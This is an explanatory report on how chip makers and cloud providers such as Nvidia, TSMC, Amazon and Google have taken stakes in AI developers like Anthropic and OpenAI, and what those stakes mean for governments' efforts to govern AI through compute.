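# Chip and cloud suppliers as shareholders in AI developers, and what this means for compute governance

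## How are AI chips made, and why do governments try to control AI through them?

Compute governance means steering the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by observing, allocating or restricting the computing power, or compute, that it needs. Companies that train their own large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and Mistral in France, get this computing power through a chain of suppliers, and some stages of the chain have only one to three firms. Governments already intervene in this chain, chiefly through export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, technology or services to certain countries or users. By November 2026, companies at every stage of the chain, from lithography machines to cloud services, held or had agreed to buy stakes in AI developers.

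### From the lithography machine to the AI developer

An AI accelerator is a chip for training and running AI models. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Most of the companies relevant here are involved at some stage in making a single such GPU or putting it to use.

ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machine that prints the chip's finest features. It bounces extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light off a patterned mask and onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Etching and other treatments then turn the pattern into part of a circuit, and the factory repeats the cycle layer by layer. No other company makes EUV machines. They took several decades and billions of dollars to develop (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*), so a rival is unlikely to appear soon. Some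 engineers think that older lithography could also produce high-end chips, though much less efficiently.

The buyer of the machine is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia has no chip factories and relies mainly on TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC had 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). These shares cover chips of every kind and depend on how the market is defined. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, forecasts a TSMC share of only 44% for 2026 under a wider definition, "Foundry 2.0", which also includes companies that manufacture their own non-memory chips. The narrower market is the relevant one for accelerators because they need the most advanced production lines, which at TSMC were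 full in mid-2026.

A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so each accelerator has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips right beside the processor. Three companies make HBM. Counterpoint Research (2026) puts their rounded shares in the second quarter of 2026 at 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for the American company Micron. Demand for HBM so exceeds supply that memory makers have moved capacity away from ordinary memory. S&P Global (2026) reported in March that analysts expected SK hynix's average price for conventional memory to rise 265% within the year.

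TSMC usually also does the next step, advanced packaging, in which it mounts the processor and the memory on a common base so that the two work as one component. Nvidia, which designed the chip and ordered its manufacture, then sells the result to server makers and data-centre owners.

Most AI developers rent their GPUs from cloud providers, which buy the chips and install them by the thousand in data centres. OpenAI's computing power comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist provider CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its capacity on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so it uses the same chips for years.

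### How few companies there are

The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put most of these steps on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is. One takes each firm's market share in per cent, squares it, and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, while four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one large firm and many small ones scores much higher than a market with the same number of equal firms. In high-bandwidth memory, Counterpoint Research put the three makers' market shares at 57%, 22% and 21% in the last quarter of 2025. This gives 57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174, the value Akimitsu reports. Dividing 10,000 by that number gives 2.4, so the market was about as concentrated as one with 2.4 equal firms.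 Samsung has gained market share since then, and the shares for mid-2026 give about 3,900.

United States agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. These are Akimitsu's figures, compiled in July 2026 and drawn mostly from 2025 data:

| Step | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Leading-edge chip manufacturing | Taiwan, 92% | not available |
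| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| AI accelerators | one firm, 86% | not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip-design software | top three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| Cloud infrastructure | top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of leading AI models | top provider, 19% | about 1,150 |

Concentration is low among AI developers and their cloud providers, and rises steeply towards the companies that make the chipmaking machines. A chokepoint is a step so concentrated that whoever controls it controls the steps that follow. Akimitsu sees a problem here for competition policy, because an American merger authority can act on the cloud and model companies, which are the least concentrated, but cannot create a second maker of EUV machines. Governments that want to change the upper part of the supply chain have to use export controls and industrial policy.

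The 86% figure for accelerators, which can only refer to Nvidia, rests on unnamed analysts' estimates. It makes more sense as a share of sales, which hardly include the chips Google designs for its own data centres. It cannot be a share of all existing AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia GPU), roughly a quarter of the world's total, and that almost 4 million of that comes from Google's own accelerators, called TPUs. TPUs would then supply nearly a fifth of the world's capacity, leaving at most about four fifths for Nvidia and everyone else. Nvidia still leads, but a large developer that can rent TPUs has an alternative.

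The cloud figure, by contrast, understates how concentrated AI computing power is. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) counts business spending on all cloud infrastructure, whether or not it is used for AI. It gives Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20% and Google 13% in the third quarter of 2025. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) uses newer Synergy data and reports shares of 26%, 19% and 16% a year later, so the three companies' joint share slipped from 62% to about 61%. Ownership of AI chips has instead become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

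The top ten in the newer cloud ranking also unexpectedly includes SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in 2026 and has 3% of the market, and Anthropic, which has 2%. Google has long been both a supplier and a user of computing power, and the distinction between the two is becoming even less clear.

### Why computing power is a handle on AI

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people. Governments have trouble controlling most of these. In the 1970s the United States tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed, because anyone who knows an idea can pass it on for free. Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen that included OpenAI researchers and academics, argued in 2024 that computing power differs from the other inputs in four ways.

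Compute is detectable because large clusters need permits, power lines and a great deal of money. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by cutting its power. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Finally, the chips come from the concentrated supply chain described above, so a rule that binds a handful of companies affects nearly everyone who wants to train a large model.

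Sastry and colleagues derive three uses from these properties. The first is visibility, which means knowing who is building what. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required American companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, to share the results of safety tests, and to report large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it is now only an example of the method.

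Allocation, the second use, means influencing who gets computing power. Public research clusters give academics access they could not otherwise afford, while export controls deny access to certain countries. The United States began restricting exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2019 and of AI chips in 2022, and it tightened the chip rules in each of the next three years (Egan 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*). In January 2025 the Biden administration capped chip exports to most countries, but the next administration withdrew the rule within months.

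The third use, enforcement, means stopping or punishing those who break a rule. Under one proposal, a cloud provider would let a developer run a very large computing job only after the developer submitted safety audit results, and would cut off access if it found a violation. Other proposals would build restrictions into the chip itself, for instance through a digital licence that a regulator must renew, but Sastry and colleagues call such mechanisms highly speculative.

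Among attempts to control AI through chips, export controls have the longest record by which to judge how well they work. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Part of that fall must come from the enormous purchases of American cloud companies, which would have shrunk everyone else's share even without the controls. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips (one study put them at more than 100,000 in 2024, with wide uncertainty) and any computing power Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Within China, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power, at least on paper specifications. Critics of the controls predicted this, arguing that a large customer denied a product would pay someone else to build an alternative.

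A deeper objection is that training keeps getting more efficient. According to research that Egan cites, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs a giant cluster today will need an eighth of that computing power in two years, and a legal threshold set in numbers of operations becomes outdated just as fast. Egan replies that advancing the frontier still takes more computing power each year, and quotes the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who said his company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. The two points are compatible, because control over chips delays progress at the frontier but does little about abilities that are a few years old. Sastry and colleagues concede this limit and add that monitoring can expose private data and trade secrets, and that a government may abuse the power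 to switch off computing.

Officials are also limited in what they can see from outside. The world's AI computing power equals about 20 million H100s, and most of it does not yet go to the leading developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A satellite picture of a data centre is therefore little help in working out whose model is training inside. The cloud provider does know how much computing power each customer uses, because it bills them for it. This leaves regulators dependent on the supplier for both information and enforcement, which Sastry and colleagues saw as a weakness. They wrote that cloud companies have "flawed incentives", since they earn more by granting access than by refusing it. They proposed that regulators make the decisions and the companies only carry them out.

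### What a share gives its owner

A supplier that takes a stake in an AI developer gains a further incentive, whose strength depends on the kind of stake. A shareholder receives part of any profits the company pays out, can sell the share, and is entitled to part of whatever remains if the company closes and has paid its debts. An ordinary share also carries a vote, most importantly in electing directors. Access to information is less automatic, but large investors in private companies usually negotiate for it and may obtain regular accounts or an observer who attends board meetings without voting. A minority stake is too small to control the company by votes alone.

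Suppose a supplier invests $1 billion in a developer whose shares cost $100 each. It can buy 10 million ordinary shares, which it can vote, or 10 million non-voting shares, which carry the same claim on value but generally no vote. Either holding would be worth $2 billion if the share price doubled and $500 million if it halved.

With a convertible note, the supplier lends the $1 billion and may later exchange the loan for shares at a price set by terms fixed in advance, such as $100 each. If the shares reach $200, the supplier can convert the loan into shares worth $2 billion. If they fall to $50, it can remain a lender and ask for its money back, and lenders are repaid before shareholders if the company fails. The supplier normally has no shareholder vote until it converts.

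A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a set price, often only after certain conditions are met. These can be commercial, such as the delivery of a certain volume of chips. A supplier with warrants for 10 million shares at $100 each pays little or nothing upfront. If the shares later trade at $200, it can buy $2 billion worth of shares for $1 billion, but it would let the warrants lapse if the price were $50.

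Voting rights are thus a poor measure of a supplier's financial interest in a developer, since a supplier with no vote can still gain or lose billions depending on the developer's success. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of market concentration doesn't capture such a stake either, because it is calculated from market shares, which don't change when a chip designer buys a tenth of a developer.

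Compute governance relies on suppliers to count chips, report on customers and, as a last resort, cut them off. It assumes that suppliers are independent of the AI developers they supply, but many now own part of those developers. A part-owner may learn more about what a developer is doing, but it also has more to lose by reporting the developer or cutting it off. Can governments still control AI through computing power under these conditions, and does part-ownership make that control stronger or weaker?

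## Which chip and cloud suppliers own part of which AI developers?

By late November 2026, at least eleven suppliers of computing power held or had agreed to buy shares in one or more of four AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. Ten of them, all but ASML, held or had agreed to buy shares in Anthropic. These ten included the two largest foundries, TSMC and Samsung, and all three makers of high-bandwidth memory.

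The table lists suppliers in supply-chain order, from lithography to cloud services. Anthropic's flotation, its first sale of shares to the public, was on 19 November 2026. "Placement" marks share purchases that suppliers signed for alongside the flotation, with payment due straight afterwards. For these, the percentage covers only the newly bought shares unless the row gives a total. Dashes mark missing details.

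| Investor | Developer | Amount | Share of company | Vote | Date | Paid or promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Mistral | €1.3 billion | about 11% | — | Sept 2025 | paid |
| TSMC | Anthropic | $500 million | 0.05% | — | Nov 2026 | placement |
| TSMC | OpenAI | up to $500 million | — | — | Nov 2026 | board approval |
| Samsung, SK hynix | Anthropic | — | — | — | May 2026 | joined funding round |
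| Micron | Anthropic | — | — | — | May 2026 | joined funding round |
| Micron | Anthropic | $1 billion | 0.09% | — | Nov 2026 | placement |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30 billion | — | — | Feb 2026 | probably paid in stages |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | $10 billion | 0.91% | — | Nov 2026 | placement |
| Nvidia | xAI | — | — | — | Jan 2026 | joined funding round |
| Nvidia | Mistral | — | — | — | Sept 2025 | joined funding round |
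| AMD | Anthropic | $2.5 billion | 0.23% | — | Nov 2026 | placement; up to $2.5 billion more promised |
| Broadcom | Anthropic | $1 billion | 0.09% | — | Nov 2026 | placement |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $13 billion | about 27% | — | Oct 2025 | $11.6 billion paid by then |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | $1 billion | 0.09% | — | Nov 2026 | placement |
| Amazon | OpenAI | up to $50 billion | — | — | Feb 2026 | $15 billion first, the rest on conditions |
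| Amazon | Anthropic | about $18 billion | 14.6% in total | no | Nov 2026 | paid; more shares due from notes |
| Google | Anthropic | about $33 billion | 13.4% in total | no | Nov 2026 | $23 billion earlier, $10 billion in placement |

### Lithography, chip manufacturing and memory

ASML led Mistral's funding round in September 2025, investing €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company and a seat on a committee that advises on strategy. Its share is the largest in the table, by percentage, outside the cloud companies.

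TSMC followed a year later with much less money. On 10 November 2026 its board approved investments of up to $500 million each in Anthropic and OpenAI (Chen 2026, *TSMC plans investments in Anthropic, OpenAI*). According to Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, the Anthropic money was for common shares at the flotation price and the OpenAI money is for preferred stock. Holders of preferred stock are usually paid before common shareholders when a company closes or is sold. The approved amounts were only maximums. TSMC later signed for the full Anthropic amount, but by mid-November it had announced nothing further for OpenAI.

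This was a new kind of investment for TSMC, which had mostly backed chip designers that might become customers. Newtalk's *台積電壓線入股Anthropic和OpenAI 同步成立投資子公司* (2026), a Taiwanese report, reports several explanations. An analyst at Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute argues that TSMC, Nvidia and the cloud companies all need Anthropic and OpenAI to survive until they have paid for their data centres. An industry veteran expects TSMC to get a clearer view of demand at the end of the supply chain. An unnamed analyst points out that OpenAI is already close to being a direct customer, because TSMC makes Jalapeño, the chip OpenAI designed with Broadcom.

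All of these motives concern future orders. The two stakes together come to at most $1 billion, while the veteran puts TSMC's yearly profit at nearly $90 billion and the board approved $40.9 billion of capital spending on the same day. TSMC could lose the whole investment without much harm, so the shares give it little reason to protect either developer, and the chip orders give it far more.

On 28 May 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and that the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix had joined the round as "strategic infrastructure partners". It did not publish how much each of them invested. It said the relationships would help it expand its computing power reliably, a plausible motive when memory was scarce that year. The round included $15 billion that cloud companies had promised earlier. Amazon supplied $5 billion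 of that, and Anthropic did not name the source of the other $10 billion.

### The placement beside Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares to seven of its suppliers in a private placement, which is a sale to chosen buyers rather than to the public, at the flotation price of $83 a share. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and TSMC $500 million. AMD is Nvidia's main American rival in accelerators, and Broadcom helps other companies, including Google, design their own accelerators.

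The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, worked through the terms in the final prospectus, the document that describes the company and the sale to investors. Each supplier had signed for a fixed sum before anyone knew the price, so the price decided how many shares it got:

shares = sum promised ÷ flotation price

At $83 a share, Nvidia's $10 billion comes to about 120.5 million shares. Anthropic had first told investors to expect a price between $70 and $78. At the $74 midpoint, the seven would have received 351.4 million shares in total. At $83 they received 313.3 million, or 2.37% of the company.

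The suppliers paid the same price as the public, and Anthropic saved the banks' fee of about 56 cents a share, or about $176 million on the placement. Each buyer was responsible only for its own purchase, and the flotation would have gone ahead even if the placement had failed. The buyers did not agree to a lock-up, the usual promise to hold shares for some months after a flotation, so the purchase alone does not prove a long-term commitment to Anthropic. Securities law still restricts how quickly they can resell.

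At least two of the seven purchases carried out older agreements. Google used an option it had obtained earlier in 2026, when it agreed to buy notes from Anthropic. In July, AMD had promised to invest up to $5 billion as part of a contract to supply hardware, and the placement covered half of that. The placement therefore doesn't show that all seven companies decided in November that Anthropic was good value at $83.

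The public part of the flotation raised $81.3 billion, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, so suppliers provided almost a quarter of the money Anthropic raised that week through the placement. But none of the seven bought as much as 1% of the company in it. Google's total of 13.4% is much higher because it already owned 1.65 billion shares.

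### Nvidia's portfolio

Nvidia is the only supplier in the table with a stake in all four developers. Its largest promise was $30 billion to OpenAI in late February 2026, most of the $40 billion or more it committed to other companies in the first four months of the year, according to The Next Web's *NVIDIA tops $40bn in AI equity bets in 2026* (2026). Mistral named Nvidia among the investors in its 2025 round, and xAI did the same in January 2026. SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares a month later, so Nvidia's xAI stake will have become a stake in SpaceX unless Nvidia has sold it.

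Nvidia's accounts suggest that by 26 April, the end of its first quarter, it had not yet paid all of the $30 billion it promised OpenAI. Its report for the quarter to 26 July lists net additions to shares in private companies of $31.0 billion for the half-year and $13.1 billion for the second quarter, which leaves $17.9 billion for the first. Nvidia could have paid OpenAI in full by then only if it had also sold a large amount of such shares.

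The same accounts show that on 25 January 2026 Nvidia held $35.1 billion of shares in other companies, with $12.9 billion in listed companies and $22.3 billion in mostly private ones. By 26 April the total was $73.6 billion. Webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026) reports from the latest results that it was $109.7 billion on 25 October, with $44.2 billion in listed companies and $65.5 billion in mostly private ones. The portfolio had tripled in nine months, before the Anthropic placement added another $10 billion.

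Much of this money is not in AI developers. The total includes specialist cloud providers such as CoreWeave and Nebius, and Nvidia has also promised money to Corning, which makes optical fibre for data centres. Nvidia names few of the companies in its reports, so outsiders can't work out how much is invested in developers alone. The value of its private shares is also uncertain. Nvidia records them at the price it paid and changes that figure only when there is a new price, such as from another funding round, or when it judges that the shares have lost value. A stake can be worth far more than the accounts show until someone else trades shares in the same company.

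Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on AI companies' stock in nine months, close to the $61.2 billion it spent on its own shares over the same period (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*). A year earlier it had spent only $4.95 billion on other companies' stock. The analyst James Kisner told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was now "double exposed", since a slump in AI would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its shares in customers. Nvidia had net income of $65.3 billion in the latest quarter, so it could survive heavy losses on the portfolio. The exposure matters more as an incentive, because it gives Nvidia a second reason to want its customers to keep growing.

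At an investor conference in March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic would probably be its last in either, because he expected both to go public. When Anthropic went public eight months later, Nvidia invested $10 billion in it.

Huang's remark and the placement could be consistent if Nvidia was keeping an earlier promise. In November 2025 it had disclosed an agreement to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors suggest, by inference, that the placement fulfilled this agreement, and the matching amounts make this plausible. But Anthropic said in February 2026 that its funding round that month already included part of what Nvidia and Microsoft had promised. If so, $10 billion in November would take Nvidia above its original limit, and at least some of the money must have come from a later decision. In that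 case Huang's remark, which he had qualified with "probably", was a poor forecast.

On 12 November, before the purchase was complete, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as chief executive and director with immediate effect. The finance chief, Colette Kress, would run the company until the board found a successor. The board expected commitments to customers to continue without interruption. Parekh nevertheless interpreted the departure as a pause in Nvidia's financing of the industry.

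Evidence from the following week favours the board. Anthropic's final prospectus of 19 November still included Nvidia's $10 billion. On 17 November, Nvidia had reported $20 billion in commitments to buy shares in other companies, down from $25 billion in July, but did not make clear whether this included the Anthropic purchase. The same day, it announced that it had agreed to buy all of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open AI models (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

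Nvidia may take fewer new stakes. Kress told analysts that returning money to shareholders was a "super top priority", and she stressed helping Nvidia's own suppliers, who need capital to expand. She was cautious about financing customers' data centres, which she said took a lot of work to assess. Kisner expects her to continue Huang's strategy with "a little more conservatism". Huang's departure has changed who decides on new investments, but so far Nvidia has kept its existing ones.

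### The cloud companies

The companies that rent out computing power hold the largest stakes. At the flotation price, Amazon's 1.94 billion Anthropic shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's 1.77 billion about $147 billion, but none of these shares carries a vote. TSMC's placement shares were worth $0.5 billion.

Lichtenberg estimates that they have invested roughly $51 billion in total and made a paper gain of about $260 billion. They had recorded much of that gain in their accounts before the flotation. Amazon recorded gains of $62.9 billion on its holdings in private companies between January and September 2026, largely from Anthropic, and Google's parent Alphabet has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on a private stake.

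Amazon's 14.6% stake also understates its claim on Anthropic. Amazon had $6.2 billion of notes convertible into 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each. At $83 a share, those shares are worth $152.8 billion, nearly 25 times what Amazon lent. Only 293 million were due to convert at the flotation, because the contract bars conversions that would lift Amazon above 12% of Anthropic, and Amazon chose not to waive that limit. The limit must be based on a wider share count than the 14.6% is, since Amazon converted notes under it and still ended up with more than 12% of the shares in issue.

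The other 1.55 billion shares will arrive quarter by quarter as room opens under the limit, and Anthropic will repay in cash whatever has not converted when the notes fall due. If all of them converted at once, Amazon would own

(1.94 + 1.55) ÷ (13.22 + 1.55) = 23.6%

of the company, with all figures in billions of shares. On Amazon's economic interest in Anthropic, this is the more informative number.

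These percentages depend on which shares are counted. Anthropic had 13.2 billion shares in issue after its flotation, worth $1.10 trillion. Cape Fear Advisors also counts the shares Anthropic may still have to issue, for example to employees and to Amazon, which brings the total to 18.1 billion, worth about $1.5 trillion. Google's stake is 13.4% of the shares in issue but 9.8% of this larger total. News reports that value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and give Google 13.4% of it combine the value of the larger total with a percentage of the smaller one.

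Microsoft has the largest known share of OpenAI of any cloud company. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27%, then worth about $135 billion. OpenAI has issued many new shares since, which will have reduced that percentage. Some went to Amazon, which agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion, with $15 billion due at the start and the rest dependent on conditions. Microsoft and Amazon therefore each own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and they also sell their own AI models.

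The size of these stakes matters for compute governance because regulators would depend on cloud providers to monitor developers and, if necessary, cut off their access to compute. Amazon and Google, Anthropic's main cloud providers, have the most to lose of its suppliers if its value falls. Companies further up the supply chain own so little of Anthropic that their stakes should have little effect on their decisions.

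### How researchers have mapped the ties

*On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, May 2024) profiles 25 leading companies in the AI supply chain, from lithography firms to AI developers, and examines all 300 possible pairs of them. It also lists about 80 mergers and acquisitions worth more than $100 million. Near the developers' end of the chain, Aguirre found mostly partnerships with cloud companies, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and those of Google and Amazon with Anthropic. He suggested, as hypotheses still to be tested, that the developers wanted secure access to computing power and that the cloud companies wanted a place in AI without having to build everything themselves.

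Near the other end of the supply chain, Aguirre described how Intel, Samsung and TSMC worked with ASML, their supplier, to develop EUV lithography. In 2012 all three bought shares in ASML to help pay for it. Since Aguirre's study, ASML has invested in Mistral and TSMC in Anthropic, which moves money in the opposite direction, from suppliers down the chain to companies that use the chips.

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) replaced the hand-picked list with an automated search. They started from 36 organisations that provide large AI models, ran Google searches on each for every month from November 2022, and collected more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents. A language model then extracted every relationship described in each document and labelled it, for instance as supply, investment, ownership or partnership. The resulting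 network, which runs up to October 2026, contains about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 without those that appear only once or twice.

The jump from 25 organisations to 9,700 reflects a change of method, so it cannot measure how much the industry's ties have grown. Cen and colleagues' map is useful for finding links a reader would not think to look for, and for tracing loops in which money passes from one company to another and back. Its coverage is densest around the 36 starting points, and it excludes paid financial databases so that anyone can check the sources. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that it also misses private deals. If a memory maker joins a funding round and the amount is not published, the map can show the link but not its size.

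### What the companies disclose

Company filings ought to fill such gaps, since American law requires listed companies to report what matters to investors. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) tests this by comparing the draft prospectus that Anthropic filed on 10 November with everything its suppliers, investors and data-centre hosts filed with the American securities regulator in 2026. It counts each relationship separately, so Google's shares in Anthropic and its cloud contract with Anthropic are two ties. Both sides named each other in only four of the eighteen ties, those with Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX and the data-centre company Nscale. Eight appeared only in Anthropic's prospectus, four appeared only in the other company's filings, and neither side named the remaining two.

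Secrecy only partly explains why some suppliers don't name the AI developers they supply. A company has to report what is significant for its own business, and the same contract can be vital to one side and minor to the other. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion over seven years to the internet company Akamai. That is about $1.66 billion a year, or 39% of Akamai's revenue, and Akamai named Anthropic. Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google, but this comes to only about 4% of Alphabet's revenue each year, and Alphabet's filings refer to "a private company". The largest suppliers, which a regulator would most want to know about, therefore have the least need to name a developer. Amazon is an exception, as it names Anthropic although the contract is worth only 1.5% of its revenue a year.

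The count also uses a strict definition of a filing. It places Nvidia among the companies that did not name Anthropic in 2026, although Nvidia announced "an investment and deep technology partnership with Anthropic" in its press release on the quarter to January 2026. A careful reader of press releases would therefore have known about more than four of the ties, but the documents where investors and officials normally look did not give a complete account.

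A supplier and a developer can report different values for the same holding. On 30 September 2026, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Some difference is normal because a lender and a borrower value a loan from different positions, but neither company has explained the $15.7 billion gap.

Related-party rules, which exist to expose conflicts of interest, do not help officials much in identifying which suppliers own a stake in Anthropic. Its prospectus defines principal shareholders by the voting shares they hold. Amazon and Google hold no voting shares, so the section on principal shareholders omits them, even though they have the two largest stakes of any supplier and together own 28% of the company.

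## How do these deals tie investment to chip purchases?

Most suppliers that own part of an AI developer also sell to it, directly or through a cloud company. Their deals differ mainly in what has to happen before the supplier pays. The condition may be a working data centre, a delivery of chips or a revenue target, and some suppliers pay without any condition.

### Nvidia's investment in OpenAI

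In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a nonbinding letter of intent. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion, and OpenAI would install Nvidia systems drawing ten gigawatts of power. Nvidia would release part of the money as each gigawatt went into operation, starting in the second half of 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

Nvidia would have invested $10 billion per gigawatt if it had split the $100 billion into equal steps. Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*, reported a NewStreet Research estimate that every $10 billion invested would bring Nvidia $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments. On those figures, Nvidia would have financed about 29% of its own sales to OpenAI, and OpenAI would have needed another $25 billion per gigawatt from elsewhere for the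 chips alone.

Nvidia warned in its next quarterly filing that the plan might not become a binding contract, and it never did. Talks stalled in January 2026, and on 27 February OpenAI announced that Nvidia would buy $30 billion of its shares instead. Huang said the following week that the original $100 billion was "probably not in the cards", partly because OpenAI was moving towards a stock market listing.

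Nvidia did not make the $30 billion depend on any data centre, but OpenAI separately committed to capacity on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest accelerator generation. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, including the new money, when the round closed in March, so $30 billion corresponds to about 3.5% of the company.

The 2026 deal was smaller than the 2025 plan but riskier for Nvidia per dollar, because Nvidia could already own the shares by the time OpenAI delayed or cancelled a data centre. Under the 2025 plan, Nvidia would have paid nothing until OpenAI had a gigawatt of Nvidia chips running.

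### AMD pays in its own shares

In AMD's deal with OpenAI, the chip buyer gets shares in the supplier, rather than the supplier getting shares in the buyer. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million of its shares, which OpenAI earns as it buys AMD's chips. AMD spends no cash, but its existing shareholders end up owning a smaller part of the company.

Earning a supplier's shares by buying its chips works like a discount for the customer. Suppose a developer buys $10 billion of chips and earns 5 million of the supplier's shares at almost no cost. At $200 a share, those shares are worth $1 billion, or 10% of the purchase. If the share price rises to $300, the discount grows to 15%, so the developer has a reason to want its supplier to do well. If the developer fails, the supplier loses a customer but has no cash investment to write off.

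AMD's deal with Anthropic follows the more usual direction, with the chip supplier investing in the developer. AMD promised $5 billion on the condition that delivery and deployment of its chips reached agreed milestones. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that AMD paid half of this early by buying shares at the IPO, so only the other half still depends on chips.

### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

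A purchase commitment is a contract to pay for a minimum amount of computing power. Anthropic owes Google a minimum of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The Google commitment runs from April 2026 to July 2033 and averages about $17 billion a year. The Amazon commitment runs from May 2026 to April 2036 and averages about $11 billion a year.

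The cloud companies have to deliver first. Anthropic pays only as they hand over capacity, so a late data centre also delays the bill.

These contracts make up less than a third of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations. The obligations total $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Figures from the research firm Sacra imply revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion a year, slightly less than it owes for those twelve months, and it also has salaries and other costs. It must either keep growing or use the roughly $117 billion it kept from the flotation and the placement.

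Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has committed to pay for compute for years, while its customers can leave at any time. A fall in demand would hurt Anthropic well before it hurt the cloud companies, because Anthropic would still owe them the agreed payments, though this protects them only as long as Anthropic can pay.

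### What the suppliers lend and invest in return

Anthropic published many of its financing contracts with its prospectus but blacked out large parts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found a different condition for each supplier in these contracts.

Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, so this money depends on Anthropic's sales rather than on its use of Google's chips. The targets are secret. Just before the flotation, Anthropic could still request $20 billion under the agreement, subject to conditions. Google's $10 billion share purchase used up half of that, so it gave Anthropic cash without conditions but less new money than the headline amount suggested.

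Amazon's conditions for investing in Anthropic concern computing capacity. In April 2026 Amazon promised up to $25 billion on top of an earlier $8 billion, with $5 billion upfront and up to $20 billion tied to milestones, according to the investment firm InterCapital. In return, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. By July $15 billion of Amazon's offer remained, and it expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", according to Amazon's quarterly report, quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If Anthropic's IPO counts as one, the offer will expire in May 2029.

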